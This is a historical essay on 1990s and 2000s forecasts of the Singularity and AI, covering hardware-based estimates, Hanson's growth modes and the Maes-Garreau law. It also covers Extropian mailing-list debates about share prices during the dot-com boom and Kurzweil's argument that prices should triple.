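These estimates of the brain differ by a factor of about a thousand, and nobody knew which was right. The forecasters were not very worried, because under exponential growth even a huge error shifts the date by only a few doublings. Penrose, for example, had suggested that tiny tubes inside neurons perform quantum computing. Kurzweil replied that if this made each neuron a thousand times more complex than he had assumed, it would delay his date by only about 9 years. He put the delay at 17 years for a factor of a million and 24 years for a factor of a billion.

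A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the delays are easy to compare with those under a constant rate:

| The brain is more powerful than assumed by a factor of | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay if power doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 9 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| A million | 17 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| A billion | 24 years | 30 years | 60 years |

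Kurzweil's delays are shorter because his model is "double exponential", meaning that the growth rate itself grows. He plotted 49 calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. In the formula he fitted to such data, the doubling time falls from about 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 in 2023 and 0.7 in 2047, so each further thousandfold increase takes less time than the one before.

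The argument can tolerate large errors in estimates of the brain's computing power, but only if the trend continues for longer. If Kurzweil had underestimated that power by a factor of a billion, the acceleration would have to continue for another 24 years after 2023. At Moore's rate of one doubling every two years, the delay would be 60 years. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Bostrom was more careful and thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. After that, he wrote, forecasters would have to study what is physically possible, but this would not show when anyone will build it. Katja Grace (2015) of the research group AI Impacts found that computer prices stayed close to Moravec's graph for a long time.

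Moravec's own estimates changed over time. In 1974 he put the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations a second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new chips. His estimate was 10¹³ by the mid-1980s, and he raised it to 10¹⁴ in the 1990s after switching from counting neurons to comparing volumes. Meanwhile, the expected date moved from the mid-1980s to about 2030. The hundredfold increase in the estimate accounts for only about 14 years of that delay, or about seven doublings of computing power at the rate of the time. Most of the delay came from assuming smaller budgets. Moravec first counted on a national project, then on a supercomputer, and finally on a machine cheap enough for anyone to buy.

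### The missing software

Vinge expected many false starts in software even once the hardware was in place. He also mentioned the writer Charles Platt's objection that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge responded by naming fixed years, so that nobody could keep moving his "thirty years" forward. The dates made his forecast testable but did not explain why the earlier enthusiasts had been wrong.

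Moravec and Bostrom argued that AI had progressed slowly because the earlier machines were far too weak. Computers became cheaper between the 1960s and the 1980s, but AI budgets shrank just as quickly. Researchers went from $10 million supercomputers to $10,000 workstations, and for decades they had only about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to an insect's brain. When computing power began to rise around 1990, robots and programs improved with it. At 1 MIPS a vision program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track a patch of grey, and at 100 MIPS it could keep a van on the road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built rules at 10 MIPS and could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS.

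This was the best evidence for the hardware method, and it answers much of Platt's objection. But Moravec's examples stop at 10,000 MIPS and mostly concern perception, while his forecast was about general intelligence at 100 million MIPS. He was also arguing against the prevailing view in his field. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked the necessary theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins to develop.

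Bostrom estimated separately when the software would be ready. He proposed copying the brain's learning method rather than its contents, and argued that the method might be simple. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles hearing, that part began to respond to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can take part in reading Braille. If the cortex is a general learning device, researchers need to find only a few learning rules and a rough initial structure. Bostrom's estimate, which he called "a wild guess", was that this would take about fifteen years, until 2012. He doubted that backpropagation, then the usual way of training artificial neural networks, would work for large ones. Engineers now use it to train networks with billions of connections.

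Kurzweil granted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and also proposed copying the brain, either by slicing and scanning a frozen one or by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. He expected such robots around 2030 and a thinking machine in 2029, so the 2029 date depended on cruder methods working first. His 2001 model put a $1,000 computer with the brain's processing power in 2023, six years before the thinking machine, but trends in computer prices could not show how long the software would take.

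In *How We're Predicting AI*, a later review of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) called this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguished grind, which takes only money and work, from insight, which takes a new idea. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take, and the steady improvement of chips is the best example. They can hardly predict when somebody will have an insight. Mathematicians, for instance, rarely tried to say when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. A hardware forecast gives the date of AI only if AI needs no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasters often skipped the step of showing this.

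### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started with figures for world output that the economist Brad De Long had reconstructed from population estimates, and replaced the oldest ones with newer research. This gave him 54 data points going back two million years. He then looked for a mathematical curve that fit them, a method that needs no estimate of the brain.

A smoothly accelerating curve fits the history of economic output badly. The best one had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinite output in 2004. There was already reason to be wary of such curves, because in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson got an average error of only 1.7 per cent by assuming that the economy had passed through three modes, each with its own constant growth rate. He added the growth of animal brains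 as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Faster than the mode before by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | About 550 million years ago | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 | 145 |

The last date looks odd, since the industrial revolution began in the 18th century, but it follows from how Hanson combined the modes. If x is the old mode's output and y the new mode's, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is large, the total is roughly the larger of the two, and the switch is sudden. When a is close to zero, the two modes depend on each other and the change is slow. The best-fitting value of a for farming was 2.4, a sharp transition, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was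 0.094, so the world was still in the middle of the change. Hanson explained in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that output was therefore doubling only about every fifteen years, and was slowly approaching the six-year doubling time of a fully industrial economy.

He then supposed that another mode would follow the same pattern. If it were faster than industry by one of the factors in the table, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. As an illustration, he imagined that the new mode first became noticeable in 2041, when it raised that year's growth rate by 6 per cent (from 5 per cent to 5.3, for example). By 2047 the economy would be growing by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

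The date was much less certain than the speed. Hanson counted how many times output had doubled under each mode of growth before the next took over. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, its successor should already have arrived, in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as the growth of brains, the date was 2072. A different way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. A simpler model, which added the modes together, gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

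Hanson tested both models on data that ended in 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the true figure was 37. The model he preferred predicted only 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020, but it got the new doubling time almost exactly right. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. In the final version of the paper, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, though output might then double in days.

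The pattern rests on three speed-ups, one of which concerns brains rather than economies. Armstrong and Sotala objected that the model also conflicts with plausible views of history. Some historians hold that the industrial revolution needed Protestantism, and that Protestantism was a fluke. If both are true, no regular law could have determined when the revolution happened. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate model of the same history wrote that the early data were so bad that it was not obvious the mathematics gave more insight than a verbal debate.

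Hanson's forecast is still useful as a check on the others because it doesn't depend on estimates of the brain. In April 2000 he told the Extropians that his paper predicted an economic "singularity" (his quotation marks). A few weeks earlier, twelve days after the Nasdaq peaked, Steve Dotson had asked him on the list whether this had revived his interest in shares or he still preferred property.

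### Just in time for the forecasters?

Some observers suspected that the forecasters had chosen dates they could live to see. Many forecasters hoped that a superhuman AI would let people copy their minds into computers and so escape death. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. She presented the result in 1993 in a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", but did not publish it or keep the data.

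In 2007 Kelly stated the suspicion as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium. He named the Maes–Garreau law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope in people who wrote about other technologies. It holds that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology are due to come true within their own lifetimes. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, and half of them placed it within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to be 100. This is weak support for a claim about most predictions, especially since few people live that long.

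Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a database of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 of them, and only 12 of those (22 per cent) fell within five years of that date. If predictions were spread evenly over fifty years, a ten-year window would contain 20 per cent of them, so there is no sign that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their lives.

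Armstrong and Sotala's test was stricter than Kelly's law, which requires only that the date fall before the predictor's death. A 25-year-old who expects AI in 30 years satisfies Kelly's law but fails their test. Kelly's law is so loose that a young person can hardly break it. A more informative test is whether older people predict earlier dates, as they should if they are trying to fit AI into the years they have left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero. The law may still hold for the Singularity or for copying minds, since these might save the predictor's life and human-level AI alone would not.

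The law fits some forecasters of the period better than others. Kurzweil and Moravec were both born in 1948 and would be about 81 when the machines they predicted arrived. Kurzweil ended his 2001 essay by telling readers to look after their health "for just a little while longer", because medicine would soon add more than a year to life expectancy every year. But Yudkowsky would be about 30 at his predicted date, and Hanson would be over 100 at his, 2067. Wanting to survive could have biased Kurzweil's forecast, so his arithmetic is worth checking, but it may still be right.

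Armstrong and Sotala found better evidence for a different habit, that of predicting AI in about twenty years. About a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years in the future, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important but far enough away to avoid embarrassment. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

They also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictors correctly, 27 per cent of AI researchers and 47 per cent of futurists had put AI 10 to 25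 years away, so the habit remained but was more common among futurists. Nine years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated the original finding.

Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy were all in or near the suspicious range when they made their forecasts. But Kurzweil kept to 2029, whereas a date that only reflects a habit should get later as the years pass.

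## Did the idea shape investing during the dot-com boom?

During the boom, several people who expected the Singularity argued on the Extropians' email list about what it meant for share prices. They did not agree, and the most confident buyers among them mostly gave reasons other than the Singularity for buying. Outside the list, writers and analysts with far larger audiences among investors forecast decades of fast growth in a world still run by people.

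### An argument for infinite prices

Hal Finney made the most direct argument from the Singularity to share prices in January 1997, after another member joked that the stock market would rise exponentially. Finney started from the textbook theory that a share is worth the present value of its future dividends. If a share will pay $5 next year, its dividends grow by 3 per cent a year, and investors discount future money at 8 per cent, the share is worth $5 divided by the difference between the two rates, or $100. The value rises to $500 if the dividends grow by 7 per cent a year, and has no limit if they grow by 8 per cent or more for ever.

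Finney thought that nanotechnology, AI or self-reproducing robots could push growth past that point. Once enough investors expected this, they would put all their spare money into shares, and prices would soar a few years, or perhaps a few decades, before production did. He denied that this would be an ordinary bubble, because the buyers would hold on to their shares and the expected profits would arrive. A government might nationalise the companies first, but he thought the possible gains were large enough to outweigh considerable doubt.

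Three days later Peter McCluskey, another member, pointed out that the sum grows without limit only if the discount rate stays fixed while growth rises sharply. He asked what sane person would use a discount rate far below the growth rate. In the example, if both rates rise by four points, the share is still worth $100. He added that it makes no sense to pay much more for a company than it would cost to start a similar one. He also said that most people who buy near the peak of a bubble believe they are long-term investors at the start of a new era.

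Finney conceded the point about new companies and said he was "not really adhering to this theory". He was less willing to concede on the discount rate, which he saw as a measure of how much people dislike waiting, and he did not see why growth should affect that. McCluskey had the stronger argument here, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and so will lend only at a higher rate.

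### The investing group of 1997

That October some Extropians met to discuss their savings. Natasha Vita-More, an artist and one of the movement's organisers, described the evening in *Extropy Investing Group* (1997). She brought a list of ten mutual funds, and others brought books and strategies. Some had invested successfully for years and others had no investments, but all agreed that they had to start putting money aside. She suggested that Extropians elsewhere form similar groups to learn about companies "aligned with our way of thinking".

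Ramez Naam, who worked at Microsoft, told the list that he had found it "fairly straightforward" to make 40 per cent a year over about five years. He proposed choosing a young industry that might grow enormously over the next twenty years, such as biotechnology, space exploration or nanotechnology. An investor would buy shares in ten or so of its leading companies and keep them for a decade or two. Holding the shares that long would also defer most of the tax, which is due only when they are sold.

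When another member asked for names, Naam listed eight companies: Microsoft, Intel, Compaq, Dell, IBM, Sun, Netscape and Oracle. Dell had risen by 2,200 per cent in five years and Microsoft by what he called a comparatively measly 500 per cent. Microsoft's gain was about 43 per cent a year, so Naam's 40 per cent was roughly the return on one of the slower companies on his list during an exceptional period. He warned that a strong market had boosted the figures and that investors should expect some years of losses.

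Yudkowsky, who had just turned 18, answered that the market was clearly a bubble. Microsoft was trading at 60 times its annual earnings, when people usually considered 20 expensive. Buyers were counting on somebody else paying a higher price for their shares rather than on dividends, and he called this a pyramid scheme. He thought people should buy shares only when the company itself received the money, as it does when it first sells shares to the public. He regretted that Zyvex, a new nanotechnology company, did not accept small investors.

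Naam replied that a high price can be reasonable for a company whose earnings are growing quickly. Microsoft's had grown by 35 to 60 per cent a year for five years. If they grew by 35 per cent a year for another five, a price of 60 times current earnings would be about 13 times earnings at the end of that period. He believed that computing had so far realised perhaps one ten-thousandth of its opportunities. He accepted that the market might be overvalued by as much as half, but considered the industry attractive to anyone who could wait at least five years.

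Both men could later claim some support from the market. The Nasdaq was at about 1,740 when they wrote. It nearly tripled by March 2000, but by October 2002 it was 36 per cent below that starting level. Neither man based his case on the Singularity in these messages. Naam argued from the growth of an industry he knew, and Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any shares that people bought only to sell again.

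### Record prices in 1999

Finney returned to his argument that September in a post called *Dow 36,000* (1999). The title came from a new book by James Glassman and Kevin Hassett, who thought the Dow Jones index of thirty large American companies should stand at 36,000. It had begun the year at about 9,000. According to The Independent's *Is the Dow really heading for 36,000?*, they argued that the risk of holding shares had virtually vanished, so investors no longer needed the extra return they had always demanded for it. In the formula above, if the discount rate falls from 5 points above the growth rate to 1.25 points above it, the price quadruples with no change in growth. Finney wrote that even 36,000 looked small if one also allowed for the technologies the Extropians discussed.

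McCluskey calculated that with the Dow at 36,000, the companies in the index would be worth about twenty times the capital it had apparently taken to create them. Anyone who founded a similar company could then turn $1 into $20. People were not rushing to do this, so he thought interest rates were more likely to be too low than share prices. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021.

Some members described their own investments. In October 1999 Hanson announced that he was "completely out of US stocks", though he had a large stake in property around Washington. He based this on a graph by the Yale economist Robert Shiller, which showed that ten-year returns had usually been poor after share prices were high compared with past earnings. Max More dismissed this as little better than reading charts for patterns. He had all his investments in shares and was up more than 42 per cent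 that year. He preferred a book that predicted a Dow of 100,000 in about twenty years, and offered Hanson a bet on share prices ten years ahead.

Hanson proposed placing the bet in the market itself, if anyone sold options that ran for long enough. He also reminded More that Irving Fisher, arguably one of the century's best economists, had published a book in 1929 about how the world had changed. By Hanson's account, Fisher had persuaded Yale to put its whole endowment into shares. More blamed the depression that followed on the central bank and tariffs, and the two agreed to invest according to their own opinions. Ten years later the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was about a sixth lower than on the day Hanson announced that he had sold. He would have won the bet because of the fall in share prices, not because of his theory of growth.

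The Singularity did come up in a side argument about land. A member asked how anyone could prefer property to companies, since human ingenuity had always grown in value while natural resources became cheaper. McCluskey, citing Moore's law, replied that ingenuity had kept its value because producing more of it had always taken the same effort of raising and educating people. If machines could supply it cheaply within a few decades, he argued, ingenuity might lose value while land did not. He was still buying shares, "nervously", because he thought the baby boomers' savings might keep prices high for another ten years.

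On 29 December 1999 the Nasdaq closed above 4,000 for the first time. In *Tech stocks set records* (1999), More called the year's gain of 84 per cent the largest ever made by an American index. He suggested that Singularitarians might expect such gains to keep accelerating. He did not expect this himself, but he was "pretty bullish" about the prospects for technology shares in 2000.

Yudkowsky, who had denied that the Singularity implied anything about the market, added that he had been expecting a crash since 1994. He argued that the Nasdaq's 80 per cent rise did not reflect an equal rise in productivity. More replied that share prices also depend on interest rates, profits and how much money savers put into the market. More bet that Yudkowsky would be wrong again. In another message, More wrote that it would be a pity if transhumanists, people who want to enhance human abilities with technology,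 understood the trends so well but failed to get rich from them.

Yudkowsky then offered two possible explanations for the boom. The internet might have let many inexperienced people gamble their savings, as people did in the 1920s, or the country might have become so rich that its surplus money was creating new wealth in a self-sustaining way. He saw no sign of the second. He admitted that after five years of predicting a crash he would deserve no credit when one came, and said that at twenty he was unlikely to invest soon.

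The Nasdaq fell by 39 per cent in 2000. Even at its lowest point in 2002, it was about 50 per cent above its level at the end of 1994, so anyone who sold when Yudkowsky first expected a crash would have done worse than someone who held on throughout. Yudkowsky owned no shares, although he was working to bring about the Singularity, while More had all his money in shares, although he had predicted only a "Surge".

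### What should a believer buy?

The members came closest to a theory of investing in the Singularity in March 2000, when they replied to Dotson's question about shares and Hanson's growth paper. Hanson answered that even if he knew explosive growth would come within ten years, that would not be a reason to prefer shares to other investments. If investors are rational and equally well informed, he said, every kind of investment offers the same expected return after allowing for risk. If they are not, he would have to compare the price with the future returns, because even a very successful company is a bad investment at too high a price.

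He also pointed out that dividends made up only 3 per cent of US national income, and nobody knew whether that proportion would rise or fall during explosive growth. If national income grew tenfold while the proportion fell to 0.3 per cent, shareholders would receive the same amount as before. He was interested in property because his family had wanted to own a house.

McCluskey replied on 29 March that Hanson did have useful information. Hanson had observed that few people were interested in the possibility of a Singularity, which suggested that investors were too pessimistic about long-term growth. McCluskey argued that an investor who knows in which direction other people are wrong can profit without working out the correct price. For example, some successful strategies consist of buying shares in companies whose latest profits exceeded analysts' estimates, because the analysts' pessimism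 tends to persist for a while. Everyone was already arguing about whether to hold the S&P 500, so he thought it more productive to look for a question investors were ignoring.

He drew three conclusions:

- Long-term interest rates were probably too low. If growth speeds up, borrowers can afford to pay more and savers demand more, so a lender who ignores the possibility charges too little.
- The industries that would drive the growth were probably underpriced, if anyone could guess which they were.
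- Many "old economy" companies would lose value, because they would not share in the growth but would suffer from the higher interest rates. The $100 share in the earlier example falls to $56 if the discount rate rises from 8 to 12 per cent and its dividends grow no faster.

McCluskey concluded by warning that it might be wiser not to bet heavily on any of this until other investors had started to notice. A price can stay wrong as long as people ignore the reason to change it, and an investor who bets thirty years early may run out of money before it corrects.

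Hanson agreed the same day about interest rates, but asked what the right way was to bet on a small chance of very high real rates. An ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so its price falls when interest rates rise, and a speculator can profit by borrowing the bond, selling it and buying it back for less. But the rate on such a bond covers expected inflation as well as the real return, and Hanson presumed that lenders already charged for the risk of very high inflation. A speculator who wanted to bet on growth would therefore be paying for a bet on inflation.

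Investors could partly prepare for a jump in real interest rates. In 1997 the US Treasury had begun to sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their price depends only on the real rate. At a real rate of 4 per cent, a promise of $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation, is worth about $31 today. At 20 per cent it is worth 42 cents, so someone who had borrowed and sold such bonds before the rise could buy them back and keep nearly all the money from the sale. A more cautious saver could leave money in short-term deposits and earn the higher rate when it came. McCluskey had said in 1997 that he would value cash in such a period, although he wanted it to invest in breakthroughs that nobody had foreseen.

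The bet on higher rates would have lost money, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 6 per cent in March 2000 to less than 1 per cent in 2020. McCluskey had said only what rates ought to be if investors took the Singularity into account, so the fall does not refute that claim. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later turned the same idea into a formal test of whether markets expect transformative AI.

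Hanson also doubted that anyone could guess the winning industries, and the record supports his doubt. Naam had picked the right industry in 1997, but other companies eventually bought Netscape, Compaq and Sun. Nvidia, whose chips later trained most of the leading AI systems, did not sell shares to the public until 1999.

### June 2000

By June the Nasdaq had fallen sharply and partly recovered, and the Extropians were discussing investment again. One member worried about people who reached retirement just as a slump of several years began. Brian Atkins, who co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky that summer, recommended index funds such as the QQQ, which holds a hundred large Nasdaq companies. He said a retired person could sell a little at a time, and that "losses aren't actual losses until you sell a stock". The QQQ lost more than three quarters of its value over the next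 two and a half years, and anyone who had to live on it would have had to sell at those prices.

The investor Warren Buffett had said that people should expect lower returns than usual in the coming years. More, who had written in May 1997 that Buffett's approach made a lot of sense to him, now suspected that Buffett was wrong and did not appreciate how the economy was changing, since the internet had "barely begun to transform business". For evidence he sent readers to a website about the New Economy, where he worked as a consultant. Brian Williams agreed, and wondered whether the internet might do to established investors what a giant meteor did to the dinosaurs.

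In *Momentum trading Re* (2000), Atkins expected the internet to keep driving prices up, but thought the most money might come from momentum trading. A momentum trader buys shares that have recently risen and hopes to sell them before they fall. More (2000) replied that he had done this with good results, using fixed rules to keep emotion out of his trading. He enjoyed that the rules led him to companies with "exceedingly cool technology", and named PMC-Sierra, i2 Technologies and JDS Uniphase among the shares he had chosen. By October 2002 all three had lost more than 95 per cent of their value, so his results would have depended on when he sold.

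Buffett was right about returns. In a letter to shareholders after the crash, which Firstlinks (2020) reprinted, he compared the business model of many internet companies to a chain letter. Yudkowsky had said something similar about the market in 1997.

These exchanges show how some believers reasoned, but they are a poor guide to how believers in general invested. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians, and only those who liked arguing about money joined these discussions. The surviving archive of their mailing list begins in 1996, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*. Finney later recalled, in a passage quoted by CryptoCoinsNews, that much of the earlier discussion had been lost because the list had a policy of near-secrecy. More's Extropy Institute also had a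 separate investing list for members, but More admitted in *Subscribing to ExI's Investing in the Future list* (2000) that it could fall silent for weeks. Almost everyone gave opinions without evidence of what they owned. Whatever they bought, such a small group could hardly have moved a market worth trillions of dollars. The idea could have affected that market only if more influential people had adopted it.

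### The New Economy was a different forecast

The optimists with a large audience wrote about the New Economy. In July 1997 *Wired* published "The Long Boom" by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, and on its cover the magazine promised 25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment. The essay opened by predicting growth that might double the world economy every dozen years (quoted in Wibbels, *Wired Magazine 1997*). Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, called the essay's central idea a "smug neoliberal fantasy" in which open markets, free trade and new technology would bring peace and wealth to billions.

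That is about 6 per cent a year. The later book of the same name put sustainable growth at 4 to 6 per cent, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Either rate would have been excellent, but far short of a Singularity. In Hanson's model, a fully industrial economy grew about twice as fast even without a new mode of growth.

Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge about the Singularity in 1995, made a similar forecast. In *The Roaring Zeros*, Kelly (1999) told *Wired* readers that they and everybody else would soon be millionaires. He opened with an imagined crash in which ruined day traders leave the country on doctored passports. The alternative he saw for 2020, quoted by the media scholar Dave Karpf in a draft chapter on the period, was an America where the average household earns $150,000, plumbers charge more than doctors, and workers are so scarce that companies hire school leavers and then pay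 for their university education.

Kelly's boom would make human labour more valuable, while the Singularity that Vinge and Yudkowsky described would make it almost worthless. Vinge's signs of its approach included fewer and fewer people doing truly productive work. In the December 1999 discussion, Yudkowsky had said that he saw no way for an economy to cope with the "ultraproductivity" of AI without leaving everyone unemployed. An investor who accepted Kelly's version could go on estimating profits for decades in a familiar world.

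George Gilder, who hosted the conference where Joy met Kurzweil, came closer to the idea of the Singularity than the others. Karpf says that Gilder extended Moore's law from chips to almost every sector of the economy, which resembles Kurzweil's belief in general acceleration. But Gilder did not think computers could have minds, and he later argued in his book *Gaming AI* that they cannot think. Karpf reports that Gilder lost nearly everything in the crash.

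*Wired* also built a stock index around the idea. From June 1998 it tracked forty New Economy companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Dell, but also Disney, Marriott and Wal-Mart. The index rose by 81 per cent in its first year, and *Wired* declared that the future was "undervalued". By 2003 only ten of the original forty companies were still on the list, which had added Nvidia and Google. Enron and WorldCom had by then become famous for fraud. Karpf thinks the theory mainly gave people a comforting explanation for prices that had already risen.

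### Did anyone on Wall Street mention it?

There is little evidence that fund managers or analysts cited the Singularity during the boom. They made more modest claims to reporters. Jacoby's *A prosperous new century* (1999) quoted the chief economist of the fund company Scudder Kemper, who said that the world was entering "somewhat of a golden age". After 167 Nasdaq shares had doubled within a month, CBS News' *High-Tech Stocks Go Sky High* quoted an analyst who said that people saw the internet, rightly or wrongly, as "the next industrial revolution".

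Investors often looked only a short way ahead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tech-stock explosion* describes a survey in which more than three quarters of investors were confident that the technology sector would keep growing for the next twelve months. The head of a financial website told the newspaper that intelligent people were investing their life savings with only a vague idea that some internet share was going to be big. Someone who hoped to sell within a year did not need a theory about what machines would be able to do by 2030. Such quotations are a small sample, however, and a fund manager might have discussed superhuman machines in private.

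Even researchers who found a "singularity" in financial data did not reason as Finney had. In 2000 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted accelerating curves to world population and economic output, and both curves reached infinity at about the same date. The abstract of their paper, which J. R. Molloy copied to the Extropians, gives the date as 2052, plus or minus ten years. In *Financial singularity* (2000), Finney called it a letdown that the paper, after many pages of such graphs, ended with a choice between ecological disaster and a balanced life in harmony with nature. He also noted that a curve with so many adjustable numbers was not hard to fit.

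Economists can explain the boom without reference to machine intelligence. Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance*, published in March 2000, gives the best-known account. It lists about a dozen things that helped start the rise, including the arrival of the internet at a time of growing profits, the savings of the baby boomers, new pension plans that made employees choose their own investments, cheap online trading and much more business news. Feedback then kept prices rising, as stories of early buyers getting rich attracted new buyers, whose money raised prices again. In Shiller's account, talk of a new era spreads because prices have risen, and it helps them rise further.

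Shiller's measure of share prices, which divides the price by average earnings over the previous ten years, reached about 44 at the end of 1999, compared with 33 before the crash of 1929. But the measure was a poor guide to when prices would fall. Mankiw (1999), in *The Dow Will Hit 36,000! (Someday)*, recalled that Shiller and a colleague had warned about share prices in December 1996. Prices roughly doubled over the next three years.

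Other economists doubt that there was a bubble at all. In the formula for the $100 share, if the discount rate is only two points above the growth rate, a one-point rise in the discount rate cuts the price by a third. The true value of the Nasdaq's companies could therefore have dropped by nearly 35 per cent in a few weeks in the spring of 2000, though an essay in The New York Review of Books that year called this hard to believe.

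Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued in 2006 that uncertainty itself could justify high prices. If the dividends on the $100 share were equally likely to grow by 3 or by 7 per cent, the share would be worth $100 in the first case and $500 in the second, or $300 on average. Certain growth of 5 per cent would make it worth only $167. This reasoning resembles Finney's, because a small chance of enormous growth can dominate the price. But Pástor and Veronesi were writing about how profitable new companies might become, and their theory doesn't require a Singularity.

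The boom may have shaped the idea more than the reverse. The blog Amor Mundi (2007), which was hostile to the Extropians, held that they had attracted scholars' attention chiefly as a symptom of the technology world's exuberance in the 1990s. This view fits More, who by June 2000 was defending share prices with New Economy arguments, but not Yudkowsky or Hanson, who thought the market absurdly high. Kurzweil did publish a piece connecting acceleration with share prices and denying that the boom had been a bubble, but it appeared in March 2001, after the Nasdaq had lost more than half its value.

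## Why did Ray Kurzweil say in 2001 that share prices should triple?

Kurzweil thought share prices should triple because investors expected the economy to keep growing at a steady rate, while he expected its growth rate to double about every ten years. If investors adopted his view, he argued, they would add $40 trillion to stock markets then worth about $20 trillion. He made this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which also contains his forecasts for computing. The essay opens by promising "you" $40 trillion for reading and understanding it, and he explains much later that "you" means everybody.

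The Extropians were discussing the essay by February 2001, when it was on Kurzweil's website as a summary of a planned book. One member, signing as Hal, told their mailing list that the opening had hooked him, but that he did not have an extra $40 trillion in his pockets. Molloy (2001), in *Kurzweil Predicts*, quoted the passage on share prices and wrote that Kurzweil looked "very bullish".

### From faster growth to higher prices

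Kurzweil headed the economic part with the claim that the "double exponential growth" of the economy in the 1990s "was not a bubble". He meant that the underlying growth was real and speeding up, though he accepted that there would be speculative fever, failed companies and market corrections.

His main evidence was US labour productivity, the amount workers produce in a given time. It had grown by 1.6 per cent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 per cent after that, and in one quarter of 2000 it grew at 5.3 per cent. He thought the official figures were too low. The economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils had estimated that the quality of existing goods improved by 1.5 per cent a year, while the official price statistics allowed for only 0.5 per cent. If they were right, the government was overstating inflation, and so understating growth, by about one percentage point a year.

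Technology was also cutting costs. BP Amoco could find a barrel of oil for less than $1, down from nearly $10 in 1991. An internet transaction cost a bank one cent, compared with more than a dollar for a transaction handled by a teller. Kurzweil believed these savings explained why inflation stayed low in a booming economy. He therefore thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had no reason to keep interest rates high, and he blamed it for trillions of dollars of lost wealth. But he also wrote that the Fed had "little real power" beyond people's belief in it.

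Share prices reflect the growth that buyers and sellers expect, and Kurzweil thought nearly everyone, including professional economists, took an "intuitive linear" view in which change continues at its present rate. His example was the forecasts for Social Security, the US state pension, which he said assumed growth of 3.5 per cent a year for fifty years.

"Linear" is misleading here, because growth of 3.5 per cent a year is already exponential. At that rate, the economy would be 5.6 times as large after fifty years. On Kurzweil's own view, in which the growth rate starts at 3.5 per cent and doubles each decade, it would be about 10,000 times as large.

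Kurzweil did not expect investors to accept this at once. He predicted that they would come round over "the next several years" as evidence accumulated, and that this would keep pushing the market up. He also made three forecasts that people could check sooner:

- Recessions would still happen, but they would be shallow and short, because companies with better information would pile up fewer unsold goods.
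- Shares in e-commerce companies would probably "come back strongly" once the survivors showed that they could make a profit.
- The underlying rate of economic growth would continue to double about every decade.

### What would make a price triple?

Finney's textbook formula for the price of a share can be written with next year's dividend D, the discount rate r and the growth rate of dividends g. The dividend due in n years is worth D(1 + g)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 + r)ⁿ today. Adding up these values for all future years gives

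price = D / (r − g),

as long as g is smaller than r. Suppose a share will pay $3 next year and the discount rate is 7 per cent. If dividends grow by 4 per cent a year, the share is worth $3 divided by 0.03, or $100. If they grow by 6 per cent, it is worth $3 divided by 0.01, or $300. Two extra percentage points of growth are enough to triple the price if they last for ever, so there is nothing absurd about Kurzweil's figure in itself.

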